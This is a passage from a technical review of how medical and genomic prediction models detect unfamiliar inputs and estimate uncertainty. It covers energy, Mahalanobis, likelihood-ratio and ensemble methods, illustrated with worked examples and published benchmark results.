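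However, a model can get a good Brier score without transferring well. The Amsterdam model scored 0.087 in Boston, slightly better than the Boston model's 0.094, even though its AUROC was close to chance. A model that gives almost everyone a low risk will get a good Brier score when few patients develop shock.

Fine-tuning pathology models for robustness did not reliably fix calibration either. In Filiot and colleagues' tile-level tests, calibration error fell for five of the ten models and rose for the other five. SPECTRA also made calibration worse for several models. A hospital that retrains a model therefore still has to compare the new probabilities with outcomes in its own patients before it sets an alarm threshold.

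## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Comparing whole datasets can show that a new hospital's patients differ from the source patients on average, but not which patient, slide or cell the model should not handle. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input differs from the source data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from a classifier's outputs, from distances between embeddings, or from the probability of the input under a generative model. These three methods need different data and fail to flag different kinds of unfamiliar input.

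### Energy: using the scores that softmax discards

Softmax could not separate the earlier beta cell (scores of 9, 4 and 3) from the alpha cell (−1, −6 and −7). The energy score can, because it keeps the overall level of the scores. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{s_k/T},$$

where $s_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $T$, the temperature, is often 1. The beta cell has an energy of −9.0 and the alpha cell 1.0. High energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the detector in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) flags inputs whose negative energy is below a threshold.

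The energy score works with any classifier that outputs scores, without retraining. It fails when an unfamiliar input gets high scores. In the earlier linear model, tripling every input changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0. This lowers the energy from −2.4 to −6.1, so the more extreme input looks more familiar.

A classifier can also be more confident on unfamiliar real images than on familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average probability for that label was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Across the related types of surgery in this test, energy had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance.

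### Distance between embeddings

A distance detector runs the source data through the network and records the embeddings, usually from the layer before the final scores. For Mahalanobis distance, the user averages the embeddings of each class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$, and calculates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how embeddings spread around their centres. A new input with embedding $z$ gets its distance to the nearest centre:

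$$D(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where the source data vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an input 2 units from the centre gets a distance of 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second.

This method needs labelled source data to set up, but afterwards it needs only the class centres and covariance matrix. It assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this assumption often fails badly because the embeddings vary widely in length. Dividing each embedding by its length consistently improved detection across 44 image models.

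A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from a new input's embedding to, say, the tenth-closest source embedding. This requires no labels and no assumption about how the source embeddings are distributed, but the user has to store them and search them for every new input.

Neither distance can detect a difference that the network has not encoded. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the dog and cat embeddings overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. Cell annotation has the same weakness. In pancreas data without alpha cells, the glucagon gene hardly varies, so a routine selection of variable genes may drop it before training.

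Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the embeddings themselves by training a linear classifier on embeddings labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with these labels, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The researchers also found that Mahalanobis distance fails to use much of the information in the embeddings. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. A user therefore can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

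### Likelihood and the bacterial DNA benchmark

A generative model can learn without labels to estimate $p(x)$, how probable an input is under the source distribution. Inputs with low $p(x)$ can then be flagged as unfamiliar, but *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed how this method can fail on DNA.

Their problem came from diagnosis. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA in a patient's blood will meet species that nobody has catalogued, and by the estimates they cite, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They built a benchmark from the dates on which bacterial classes were discovered:

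| Role | Classes | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 10 | Before 2011 |
| Unfamiliar data for tuning | 60 | 2011–2016 |
| Unfamiliar data for the final test | 60 | After 2016 |

They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a typical length for a sequencing read. A neural network then learned to predict each letter from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of a fragment is the sum over its letters:

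$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{250} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

Its AUROC for detecting new classes was only 0.626 because of GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC content, but unrelated ones can too.

A simplified model shows how the share of G and C can determine the likelihood. Suppose 60% of the letters in the source data are G or C, so the model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. Every G or C adds −1.20 to the log-likelihood, and every A or T adds −1.61. A 250-letter fragment with 70% GC scores −331.4, and one with 50% GC scores −351.7, whatever order the letters are in. An unknown bacterium can get a higher likelihood than a known one just because it has more G and C.

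Ren and colleagues corrected for this with a second network, the background model. They trained it on the same source sequences after random mutations, which replaced each letter with a different one at a fixed rate. Rates of 10% to 20% usually worked well. At 20%, a ten-letter pattern survives intact only 11% of the time, but a GC content of 60% changes only to about 57%. The background model therefore learns the letter frequencies and little about the patterns typical of the known bacteria. The new score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

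$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

GC content affects the log-likelihoods from both models in nearly the same way, so subtracting one from the other cancels its effect. Suppose the fragment with 50% GC comes from a known bacterium and contains a pattern that adds 10 to its log-likelihood under only the full model.

| Fragment | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p_{\text{background}}(x)$ | LLR |
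|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacterium, 50% GC | −341.7 | −351.7 | 10 |
| Unknown bacterium, 70% GC | −331.4 | −331.4 | 0 |

The plain likelihood ranks the unknown fragment as more familiar, and the ratio reverses the order.

On the real benchmark, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.732, and to 0.755 when the background model also had a penalty on large weights. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.525, close to chance, possibly because the old and new classes share branches of the evolutionary tree. New classes were easier to detect the further they were from every known class, with a correlation of 0.57 between genetic distance and AUROC. Even 0.755 is a modest score, because it means that in about a quarter of random pairs of one known and one new fragment, the known fragment looks more unfamiliar.

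Li and colleagues give a more general reason why likelihood is the wrong quantity. The best detector ranks inputs by $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like as well as on the source data. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar values are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Even with a perfect model of the familiar data, using likelihood means flagging values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92. The likelihood ratio partly addresses this by using mutated sequences as a substitute for the unfamiliar data, and it should work best when the two are similar.

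Subtracting a background can also improve detection based on distances. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) fits a single Gaussian to all the training data and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. It reports an improvement of up to 15% in AUROC on a genomics benchmark. However, this relative distance did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance on the medical images tested by Gutbrod and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.64 versus 0.79 on related but unfamiliar inputs.

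### Far and near inputs

A far input, such as a kidney scan sent to a lung model, differs obviously from the source data. A near input, such as a related cell type or a scan of the right organ with a different scanner setting, resembles the source data. Near inputs are usually more dangerous because a person looking at the output may not notice anything odd, and because a detector can fail on them and still score well when its results are averaged over easy and hard tests.

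Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three kinds of medical image: tumour tissue, surgical video and brain scans. They counted changes in equipment or image quality separately from near inputs, which mostly had different content. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Tissue: new scanner | Tissue: near | Tissue: far | Near average, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
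| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Detectors based on class scores tended to do better than those based on embeddings on ordinary photographs, but worse on the medical images. A detector's performance on photographs is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a hospital.

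The version that combines Mahalanobis distances from all layers appears clearly best, but the way it was tuned weakens that result. It learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of unfamiliar data, and Gutbrod and colleagues took these examples from the same near datasets they used for testing, though not the same images. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left out this tuned combination because earlier work had found that such tuning biases a detector toward the examples it has seen.

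Second, the detector seems more sensitive to changes in equipment than to changes in disease. A network's early layers encode edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The detector was nearly perfect on a tumour type from a different species, institution and scanner. It did much worse when only the biology changed, on a different human tumour from the same institution and scanner as the source data.

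Images that look far from the training data to a person may not be far from it by a network's measures. The instrument classifier's far inputs were images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, but Mahalanobis distance from one layer had an AUROC of only 0.51 on them, and energy had 0.34. The classifier confidently labelled many polyp images "no instrument", which is correct if the image shows no instrument, however unfamiliar the image is. Detection also depends on the size of the unfamiliar object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studied skin photographs containing colour charts, and restricted its final analysis to charts covering less than 10% of the image because detectors caught the larger ones almost perfectly, whatever their colour.

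### CT settings that standard detectors missed

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in scanner settings, with no new disease or organ. It used planning CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017. Models predicted four outcomes: death from any cause, and the return of the cancer at the original site, in nearby lymph nodes or elsewhere in the body. For each of four scanner settings, the researchers trained models on scans from the more common range of values, then tested them on 100 other scans from that range and 100 from a different range.

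They measured predictions with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. For overall survival, the results were:

| Changed setting | C-index, familiar scans | C-index, changed scans | Energy AUROC | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.394 | 0.604 |
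| Exposure time | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.381 | 0.624 |
| Slice thickness | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.459 | 0.542 |
| Tube current | 0.743 | 0.682 | 0.420 | 0.580 |

Predictions got worse in three of the four settings, while the energy detector tended to score the changed scans as more familiar than the ordinary ones. For overall survival, each of the nine standard detectors had an average AUROC below 0.5. With 100 scans in each group, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the softmax confidence detector, at 0.497, was at chance. The energy detector's 0.41 is unlikely to be that low by chance.

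The inversion happens because of what the scores mean in a survival model. The model divides time into intervals, and training pushes the scores for early intervals down because most patients survive them. Unfamiliar scans get scores closer to zero. For example, a familiar scan with scores of −5 and −4 has an energy of 3.7. An unfamiliar scan with scores of −2 and −1 has an energy of 0.7, and this lower energy makes it look more familiar.

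Zhao and colleagues propose HazardDev, which compares the predicted hazard $h(t_i)$, the risk of the event in interval $i$ for a patient who has reached it, with its average in the training data:

$$\text{HazardDev}(x) = \sum_i \left( h(t_i) - \bar h(t_i) \right).$$

The average is the same for every patient, so HazardDev ranks scans in the same order as total predicted hazard. A very sick patient scanned with the usual settings would also get a high score. Reversing the energy score would give AUROCs of 0.606, 0.619, 0.541 and 0.580, almost identical to those of HazardDev. HazardDev therefore seems to correct the direction of the energy score without adding much information, and an AUROC below 0.63 is too low to protect patients.

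All nine detectors in the benchmark rely on the model's outputs, so it did not test distances between embeddings. The largest losses of accuracy are also uncertain because they involve few events. The C-index for the return of cancer in lymph nodes fell from 0.81 to 0.61 when exposure time changed, but only about 6% of the patients in the cohort had this outcome, or roughly six in a test set of 100. Scans with different settings may also come from different years and kinds of patient, which could account for some of the loss.

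Zhao and colleagues sorted the scans by values stored in the image files, so a hospital could find these shifts without a neural network. For example, a simple rule that reads slice thickness can identify every scan at 2.5 mm. Detectors are more useful for differences that nobody recorded.

### Detectors that do well on slides and lung scans

Two recent detectors report much better results. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, use a foundation model that places slides and written descriptions in the same embedding space. For each known diagnosis, their method, ZIO, averages the embedding of one example slide with that of a text description to make a prototype $w_c$. A new slide with embedding $z$ gets the score

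$$s(x) = \max_c\, z^\top w_c,$$

with both vectors scaled to length 1, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar slide. The familiar slides were the two most common types of lung cancer.

| Unfamiliar slides | Difficulty | ZIO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue with a different type of stain | Far | 1.00 |
| Cancers of the brain, skin and uterus | Far | 0.94–0.99 |
| Gland-forming cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas | Near | 0.95–0.99 |
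| Non-cancerous lung tissue | Very near | 0.97–0.98 |
| Rare lung cancers | Very near | 0.87 |

So the tests did include near cases, and Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.72 to 0.80 on those within the lung. But the familiar and unfamiliar lung slides came from different research collections. Pathology foundation models strongly encode which hospital a slide came from, so ZIO could have detected some of the unfamiliar slides by their origin.

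A test on brain tumours avoids that problem because all the slides came from one collection. With seven rare tumour types as the familiar classes and the other 118 types as unfamiliar, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.93. This is the best evidence that it can detect related diseases. When Kahya and colleagues used a model that embeds tiles instead of whole slides, the AUROC fell to 0.75, so the method depends heavily on the foundation model. They did not test a change of scanner alone.

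The comparison with older detectors may also overstate ZIO's advantage. Kahya and colleagues trained a classifier on the foundation model's embeddings and applied 40 other detectors to that classifier, while ZIO used the embeddings directly. As in the example of cats and dogs, training a classifier to distinguish two lung cancers does little to preserve the features that mark a third, so some of ZIO's advantage may come from skipping the classifier.

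Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, trained their detector, RF-Deep, on unfamiliar scans as well as familiar ones. It checks a model that outlines lung tumours on CT but often confidently outlines something else on other kinds of scan. RF-Deep passes the model's internal features from regions around each outline to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Training it takes about 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans.

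| Unfamiliar scans | Difficulty | Mahalanobis AUROC | RF-Deep AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | Far | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Healthy pancreas | Far | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blood clots in the lung | Near | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Chest scans from patients without COVID-19 | Near | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Both detectors used the same features, so RF-Deep's advantage on the near scans came from the examples used to train it. When the researchers left each near dataset out of training in turn, RF-Deep's AUROC on the omitted dataset was still 0.91. On scans of patients with COVID-19, which were not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance.

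Examples don't always help this much. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters. RF-Deep may have transferred well because its unseen test scans were all of the chest, like some of its training examples.

RF-Deep also has a serious weakness, obscured by its average scores, on near scans where the tumour model outlined only a small region (up to about 4 cubic centimetres). The version recommended for general use missed 69% of such scans with blood clots and 54% of those from patients without COVID-19. It missed none of the kidney or pancreas scans with similarly small outlines.

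### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

RF-Deep also flagged scans that the tumour model could handle. CT software has a setting, the reconstruction kernel, that makes images smoother or sharper. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained the detector without one group of kernels, it flagged 44% of the ordinary lung cancer scans in that group. They attribute this to other scan characteristics that vary with the kernel. The tumour model was about equally accurate across the kernel groups, so most of these warnings would have been unnecessary.

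CURE-OOD shows that some changes in the data are easy to detect but do little harm to predictions, while others do considerable harm but are hard to detect. Across its 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the loss of predictive accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with HazardDev's success at detecting the change. Even among patients with familiar scans, the models put 26% to 34% of comparable pairs in the wrong order for overall survival.

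A detector that perfectly identifies out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can still miss most of a model's errors, because the model also makes errors on familiar inputs. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 100 of them on a new machine, and a model is wrong for 20% of those 100 and 10% of the rest. It makes 20 errors on scans from the new machine and 90 on the others. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar scans would flag 20 of the 110 errors, along with 80 correct predictions.

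Making a model robust can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. For example, training a pathology model to ignore differences between scanners removes the information a detector would need to identify a new one. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about a set of unusual images improved detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. They recommend deciding first whether a model should make predictions despite a given shift or flag it. For a new scanner, making predictions is usually better, provided that tests on labelled local cases show that the model remains accurate. The model has to flag a disease missing from its label list, because none of its possible predictions would be right.

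### Choosing a detector for the expected shift

The evidence supports different first choices for different shifts:

| Expected shift | First choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong organ or stain | Metadata check, then distance between embeddings | Far images may still have familiar embeddings |
| New scanner or scan settings | Metadata check, then distances that include early layers | Flags scans that the model handles well |
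| Related disease missing from the labels | Prototypes in a foundation model's embeddings | Depends on what the embeddings encode |
| Known type of failure, with examples | Small classifier trained on those examples | Failures unlike the examples |
| DNA from unknown bacteria | Likelihood ratio | Close relatives of known bacteria |
| Concept shift | New labels from the target data | Takes time and experts |

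The energy score adds little computation to an ordinary classifier, but its results on medical images are too poor to rely on it alone. Anyone using it on a survival model should first check whether higher or lower scores indicate unfamiliar inputs.

Users can test on their own data whether a detector flags cell types missing from the training data. They remove one known type from the training data, retrain the model and the detector, and count how many cells of that type the detector flags. *SpikGPT* (2025) did this with pancreatic alpha cells and flagged a large proportion of them by leaving cells unlabelled when the top predicted probability was below 0.95. A single distinctive cell type is an easy test, so repeating it for every type, especially those similar to others in the data, shows which missing types the detector would fail to flag.

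## Estimating the model's uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate should reveal likely errors on familiar inputs too, unlike a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. For example, two patients with identical test results can have different diseases, and training on more patients with the same tests won't help the model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more labelled examples reduce it.

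Suppose two networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. They give three patients these probabilities of disease:

| Patient | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The last three columns use entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. It is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, give the usual decomposition, which for $M$ networks with average probability $\bar p$ is

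$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic part $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. Patients A and B have the same average probability and total uncertainty, but a new kind of test might help patient A, while more labelled patients like B would help the networks agree. Both parts are low for patient C, even if both networks are wrong.

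### Five estimates and their costs

The maximum softmax probability, the model's probability for the label it chose, estimates uncertainty without retraining or extra computation. However, it can't distinguish the earlier beta cell from the alpha cell, since both got 0.991.

A deep ensemble is several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and the standard deviation or the mutual information is the uncertainty. Ten networks need ten times as much storage as one, and ten times as much computation to train and run. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, found that five members of a ten-network ensemble ranked inputs by uncertainty in nearly the same order as all ten, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

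Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each step. Users normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input many times, which gives slightly different answers. The spread of these answers depends heavily on the settings. On simulated DNA, Saran and colleagues got a median standard deviation of 0.00002 with 25% dropout in one layer, 0.0035 with 25% dropout in all layers, and 0.16 with 50% dropout in all layers.

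A variational Bayesian network learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each run draws a new set of weights from these distributions. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(\text{labels} \mid w)\right] + \text{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right).$$

The first term is the average prediction error when the weights $w$ are drawn from the learned distribution $q$. The second penalises $q$ for moving away from a broad starting distribution $p(w)$, which stops the weights from collapsing to single values. Each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation, so the network has twice as many parameters as one with fixed weights.

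The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) estimates uncertainty from a single run of one network. It limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a residual network, where each layer adds a change to its input, this helps prevent different inputs from ending up with the same embedding. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each score a variance $v$ that grows as the embedding moves away from the source data. One version divides the score by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ before converting it to a probability. In a yes-or-no task, a score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.98 when $v=0$, but only 0.88 when $v=8$. TRUECAM, a system for lung cancer slides, combines SNGP with prediction sets.

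| Method | Training | Each prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Nothing extra | One run | Can be high far from the source data |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | One run per network | Computation and storage |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Often 10–100 runs | Depends on which layers use dropout, and at what rate |
| Variational Bayesian network | Twice the parameters, longer training | Often 100 runs | Sensitive to training settings |
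| SNGP | One modified network | One run | Needs a suitable design and retraining |

### How every network can agree on a wrong answer

The probabilities predicted by an ensemble's members can converge far from the training data, although ensembles are often described as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that networks agree where they had data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose three linear models are trained on source patients whose values of a blood measurement $x$ all lie between −2 and 2. The models learn that higher values mean disease, and their scores are $0.8x$, $x$ and $1.2x$.

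| | $x=1$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Probabilities of disease | 0.69, 0.73, 0.77 | 0.9997, 0.99995, 0.99999 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.032 | 0.0001 |

The scores differ ten times as much at $x=10$, but all three are so high that the probabilities are nearly the same. If a new hospital's analyser reports the measurement in different units, a healthy patient could have a value of 10, and all three models would predict disease with near certainty. Deep networks with ReLU units can also give near-certain wrong predictions, because they become linear once an input is far enough away in a given direction.

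Networks in an ensemble also share the flaws of their training data. If hospital and diagnosis are confounded in that data, all ten networks can make the same mistake. If the data had no alpha cells, none of the networks has a label for them.

### Controlled tests on genomic data

Saran and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout and a variational network, each run 100 times per input. They used three tasks:

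- Simulated DNA: which of six proteins binds a sequence of 150 letters. Each sequence contained the binding pattern of one protein.
- Real RNA: which of three proteins (MBNL1, PUM2 or QKI) binds a 150-letter stretch of human RNA.
- Single cells: which of four bone marrow cell types a cell belongs to, based on an embedding of 20 numbers.

The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probability. The researchers trained the methods to similar accuracy, then made one change at a time to the training data and measured how the scores changed. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

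In the first test, they swapped half the labels between two of the six DNA-binding proteins, JUN and MEF2A, which made the two impossible to tell apart from the training data. The best possible accuracy was therefore about 0.83, since a model could get the other four proteins right but had to guess between these two. The methods mostly reached 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 without the swap.

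This table shows the change in median uncertainty on a doubling scale, where +1 means twice as high and +6 means 64 times as high:

| Method | Two proteins with swapped labels | Four other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | +6.2 | +1.7 |
| Variational network | +6.5 | +3.2 |
| Ensemble | +4.8 | +3.6 |

All three methods therefore identified the proteins with bad labels, dropout most selectively. Swapping even 15% of the labels raised uncertainty for those proteins by 4 to 6 units. When the researchers removed the binding patterns entirely in another test, uncertainty rose by 7 to 10 units for every protein under every method.

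The swapped labels also show that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unreliable in practice. A coin-flip label is aleatoric noise, so ideally all the networks would agree on 50%, as for patient A. Instead, mutual information rose almost as much as the standard deviation. Saran and colleagues think that each network fitted the noisy labels differently. A user who saw this high epistemic uncertainty might collect more data when the problem was the labels.

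For the next test, the researchers made some classes rare. In the cell data, they cut the number of training erythroblasts (developing red blood cells) from 2,673 to 587. In the RNA data, they kept about 820 QKI sequences and added many more sequences for the other two proteins.

| Class that became relatively rare | Monte Carlo dropout | Variational network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erythroblasts | 0.0 | +5.6 | +1.2 |
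| QKI | +6.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 |

Only the variational network became clearly more uncertain about the rare class in both tasks, which is the main reason Saran and colleagues favour it. They seem too harsh in counting the ensemble's greater confidence about QKI as a failure. The larger RNA training set had nearly five times as many sequences in total and no fewer from QKI, so the greater confidence may have been justified. The erythroblast test is fairer because that class did lose training data.

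A method can respond to a rare class and still be poor at finding individual errors. On the balanced cell data, 11% of the variational network's most uncertain tenth of cells had wrong labels, compared with 1.2% of all cells. For dropout, the figures were 6% and about 1%. The ensemble's most uncertain tenth had a lower error rate than the whole test set, 0.6% compared with 1.1%. Almost all of these cells were activated CD4 T cells, so the ensemble had mostly identified a cell type. Sending them to an expert would have caught fewer errors than sending the same number of random cells.

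The ensemble was also badly calibrated on the cell data. Its average confidence was 75%, but it was right 99% of the time. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject many correct labels.

These cell results give little evidence of how the models would perform in new laboratories. Saran and colleagues trained models with one sample left out, and accuracy on that sample was always at least 0.977. However, the sample names show that four of the five omitted samples came from donors who also had samples in the training data. The fifth sample came from a new donor, and accuracy on it was about 0.99, but the training data included other samples from the same site.

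Uncertainty estimates helped the researchers find a flaw in their experiment. They had first simulated RNA, and they inspected the sequences with the highest uncertainty. Some contained a second protein's binding pattern by chance, because these RNA patterns are only 4 to 8 letters long. The labels for those sequences listed one protein when two were correct, so the researchers switched to DNA, where the patterns are longer.

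They also tried the variational network on a harder task with 27 RNA-binding proteins. Rejecting predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1 or more kept 65% of them and raised average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks true binding sites above others, from 0.20 to 0.22. Keeping only the most certain 10% raised it to 0.36. The filter removed a larger share of binding sites for the less-studied proteins, keeping 57% for the five with the least training data and 68% for the five with the most. Many of the errors confused proteins from the same molecular complex. These proteins often bind the same RNA, so a single label is partly arbitrary, and a better model could not remove all the uncertainty.

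### Human-trained models on coronavirus genomes

Saran and colleagues then applied the models trained on human RNA to eight coronavirus genomes, which they cut into windows of the same length. The windows had no labels, so the researchers tested whether uncertainty was higher for viral RNA than for human RNA.

| Method | Median, human | Median, viral | AUROC | Viral windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
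| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 41% |
| Variational network | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 35% |
| Ensemble | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 26% |

The last column uses a threshold at the 95th percentile of the human scores, which flags 5% of human sequences. It seems odd that a detector with an AUROC near 0.9 misses most of the viral windows, when the typical viral score is hundreds or thousands of times the typical human one for two of the methods. The reason is that a minority of human sequences are also very uncertain. An invented example with 100 sequences of each kind gives similar results:

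| Uncertainty score | Human sequences | Viral sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 35 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0 |

The threshold has to be above 0.25 to flag only 5% of the human sequences. A threshold that high flags 35 viral sequences and misses the 65 that score 0.15. Those 65 still score higher than 80% of the human sequences, and the other 35 score higher than 95%, so the AUROC is $0.65 \times 0.80 + 0.35 \times 0.95 = 0.85$. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would flag every viral sequence, along with 20% of the human ones.

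AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable. Anyone choosing an uncertainty estimate should therefore also check what share of unfamiliar inputs it flags at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

It is also unclear whether the models were responding to the virus. All the human test sequences were known binding sites of one of the three proteins. The viral windows covered whole genomes, so many probably contained no such site, and the models had no label for "none of these". Human RNA without a binding site might have produced high uncertainty too, and testing such RNA would show whether it does. Coronavirus genomes are also richer in A and U than human RNA, so counting letters alone might have distinguished many of the viral windows from the human sequences.

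### Finding errors and finding new cell types

Another study by the same group, *BASILISC* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026), tested whether one uncertainty score can detect both errors and new cell types. The researchers trained networks to predict whether two bone marrow cells are of the same type, given the gene activity of one cell and a map of which parts of the other cell's DNA are open to proteins. They compared BASILISC, a variational network, with several alternatives.

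They left out each of 22 cell types in turn. Finding errors meant giving higher uncertainty to wrong predictions about known types than to right ones. Finding novelty meant giving higher uncertainty to matching pairs of the omitted type than to matching pairs of known types. When the two cells could come from different batches, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Errors on known types | New cell type |
|---|---|---|
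| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.843 | 0.707 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.850 | 0.671 |
| BASILISC | 0.834 | 0.619 |
| Ordinary network | 0.840 | 0.564 |
| Linear classifier | 0.844 | 0.490 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.538 | 0.667 |

The ordinary network's uncertainty is how close its probability is to 0.5, which is equivalent to softmax confidence in a yes-or-no task. This measure detected errors about as well as the methods that need many runs or several networks. When both cells came from the same batch, the network-based methods scored 0.83 to 0.87 at detecting errors and 0.58 to 0.71 at detecting novelty.

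Saran and colleagues explain why the extra computation didn't help with errors. If a pair's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_z$, its probability varies by roughly

$$\text{SD} \approx \bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,\sigma_z.$$

With $\sigma_z=0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.125 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.005 at 0.99. It therefore depends mostly on how close the probability is to 0.5, and the ordinary network already provides that probability. The same formula explains why the three linear models appeared to agree at $x=10$. Measuring the spread of the scores before converting them to probabilities might preserve more of the disagreement, but these studies did not test that.

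BASILISC was only slightly better than the ordinary network at finding new types. Its average AUROC over both kinds of pair was 0.627, so a known pair looked more uncertain than a new one in more than a third of comparisons. Applying the variational method to every layer, instead of only the last two, raised the average to 0.683. Dropout was better still, at about 0.71, and plain similarity between the embeddings scored 0.68.

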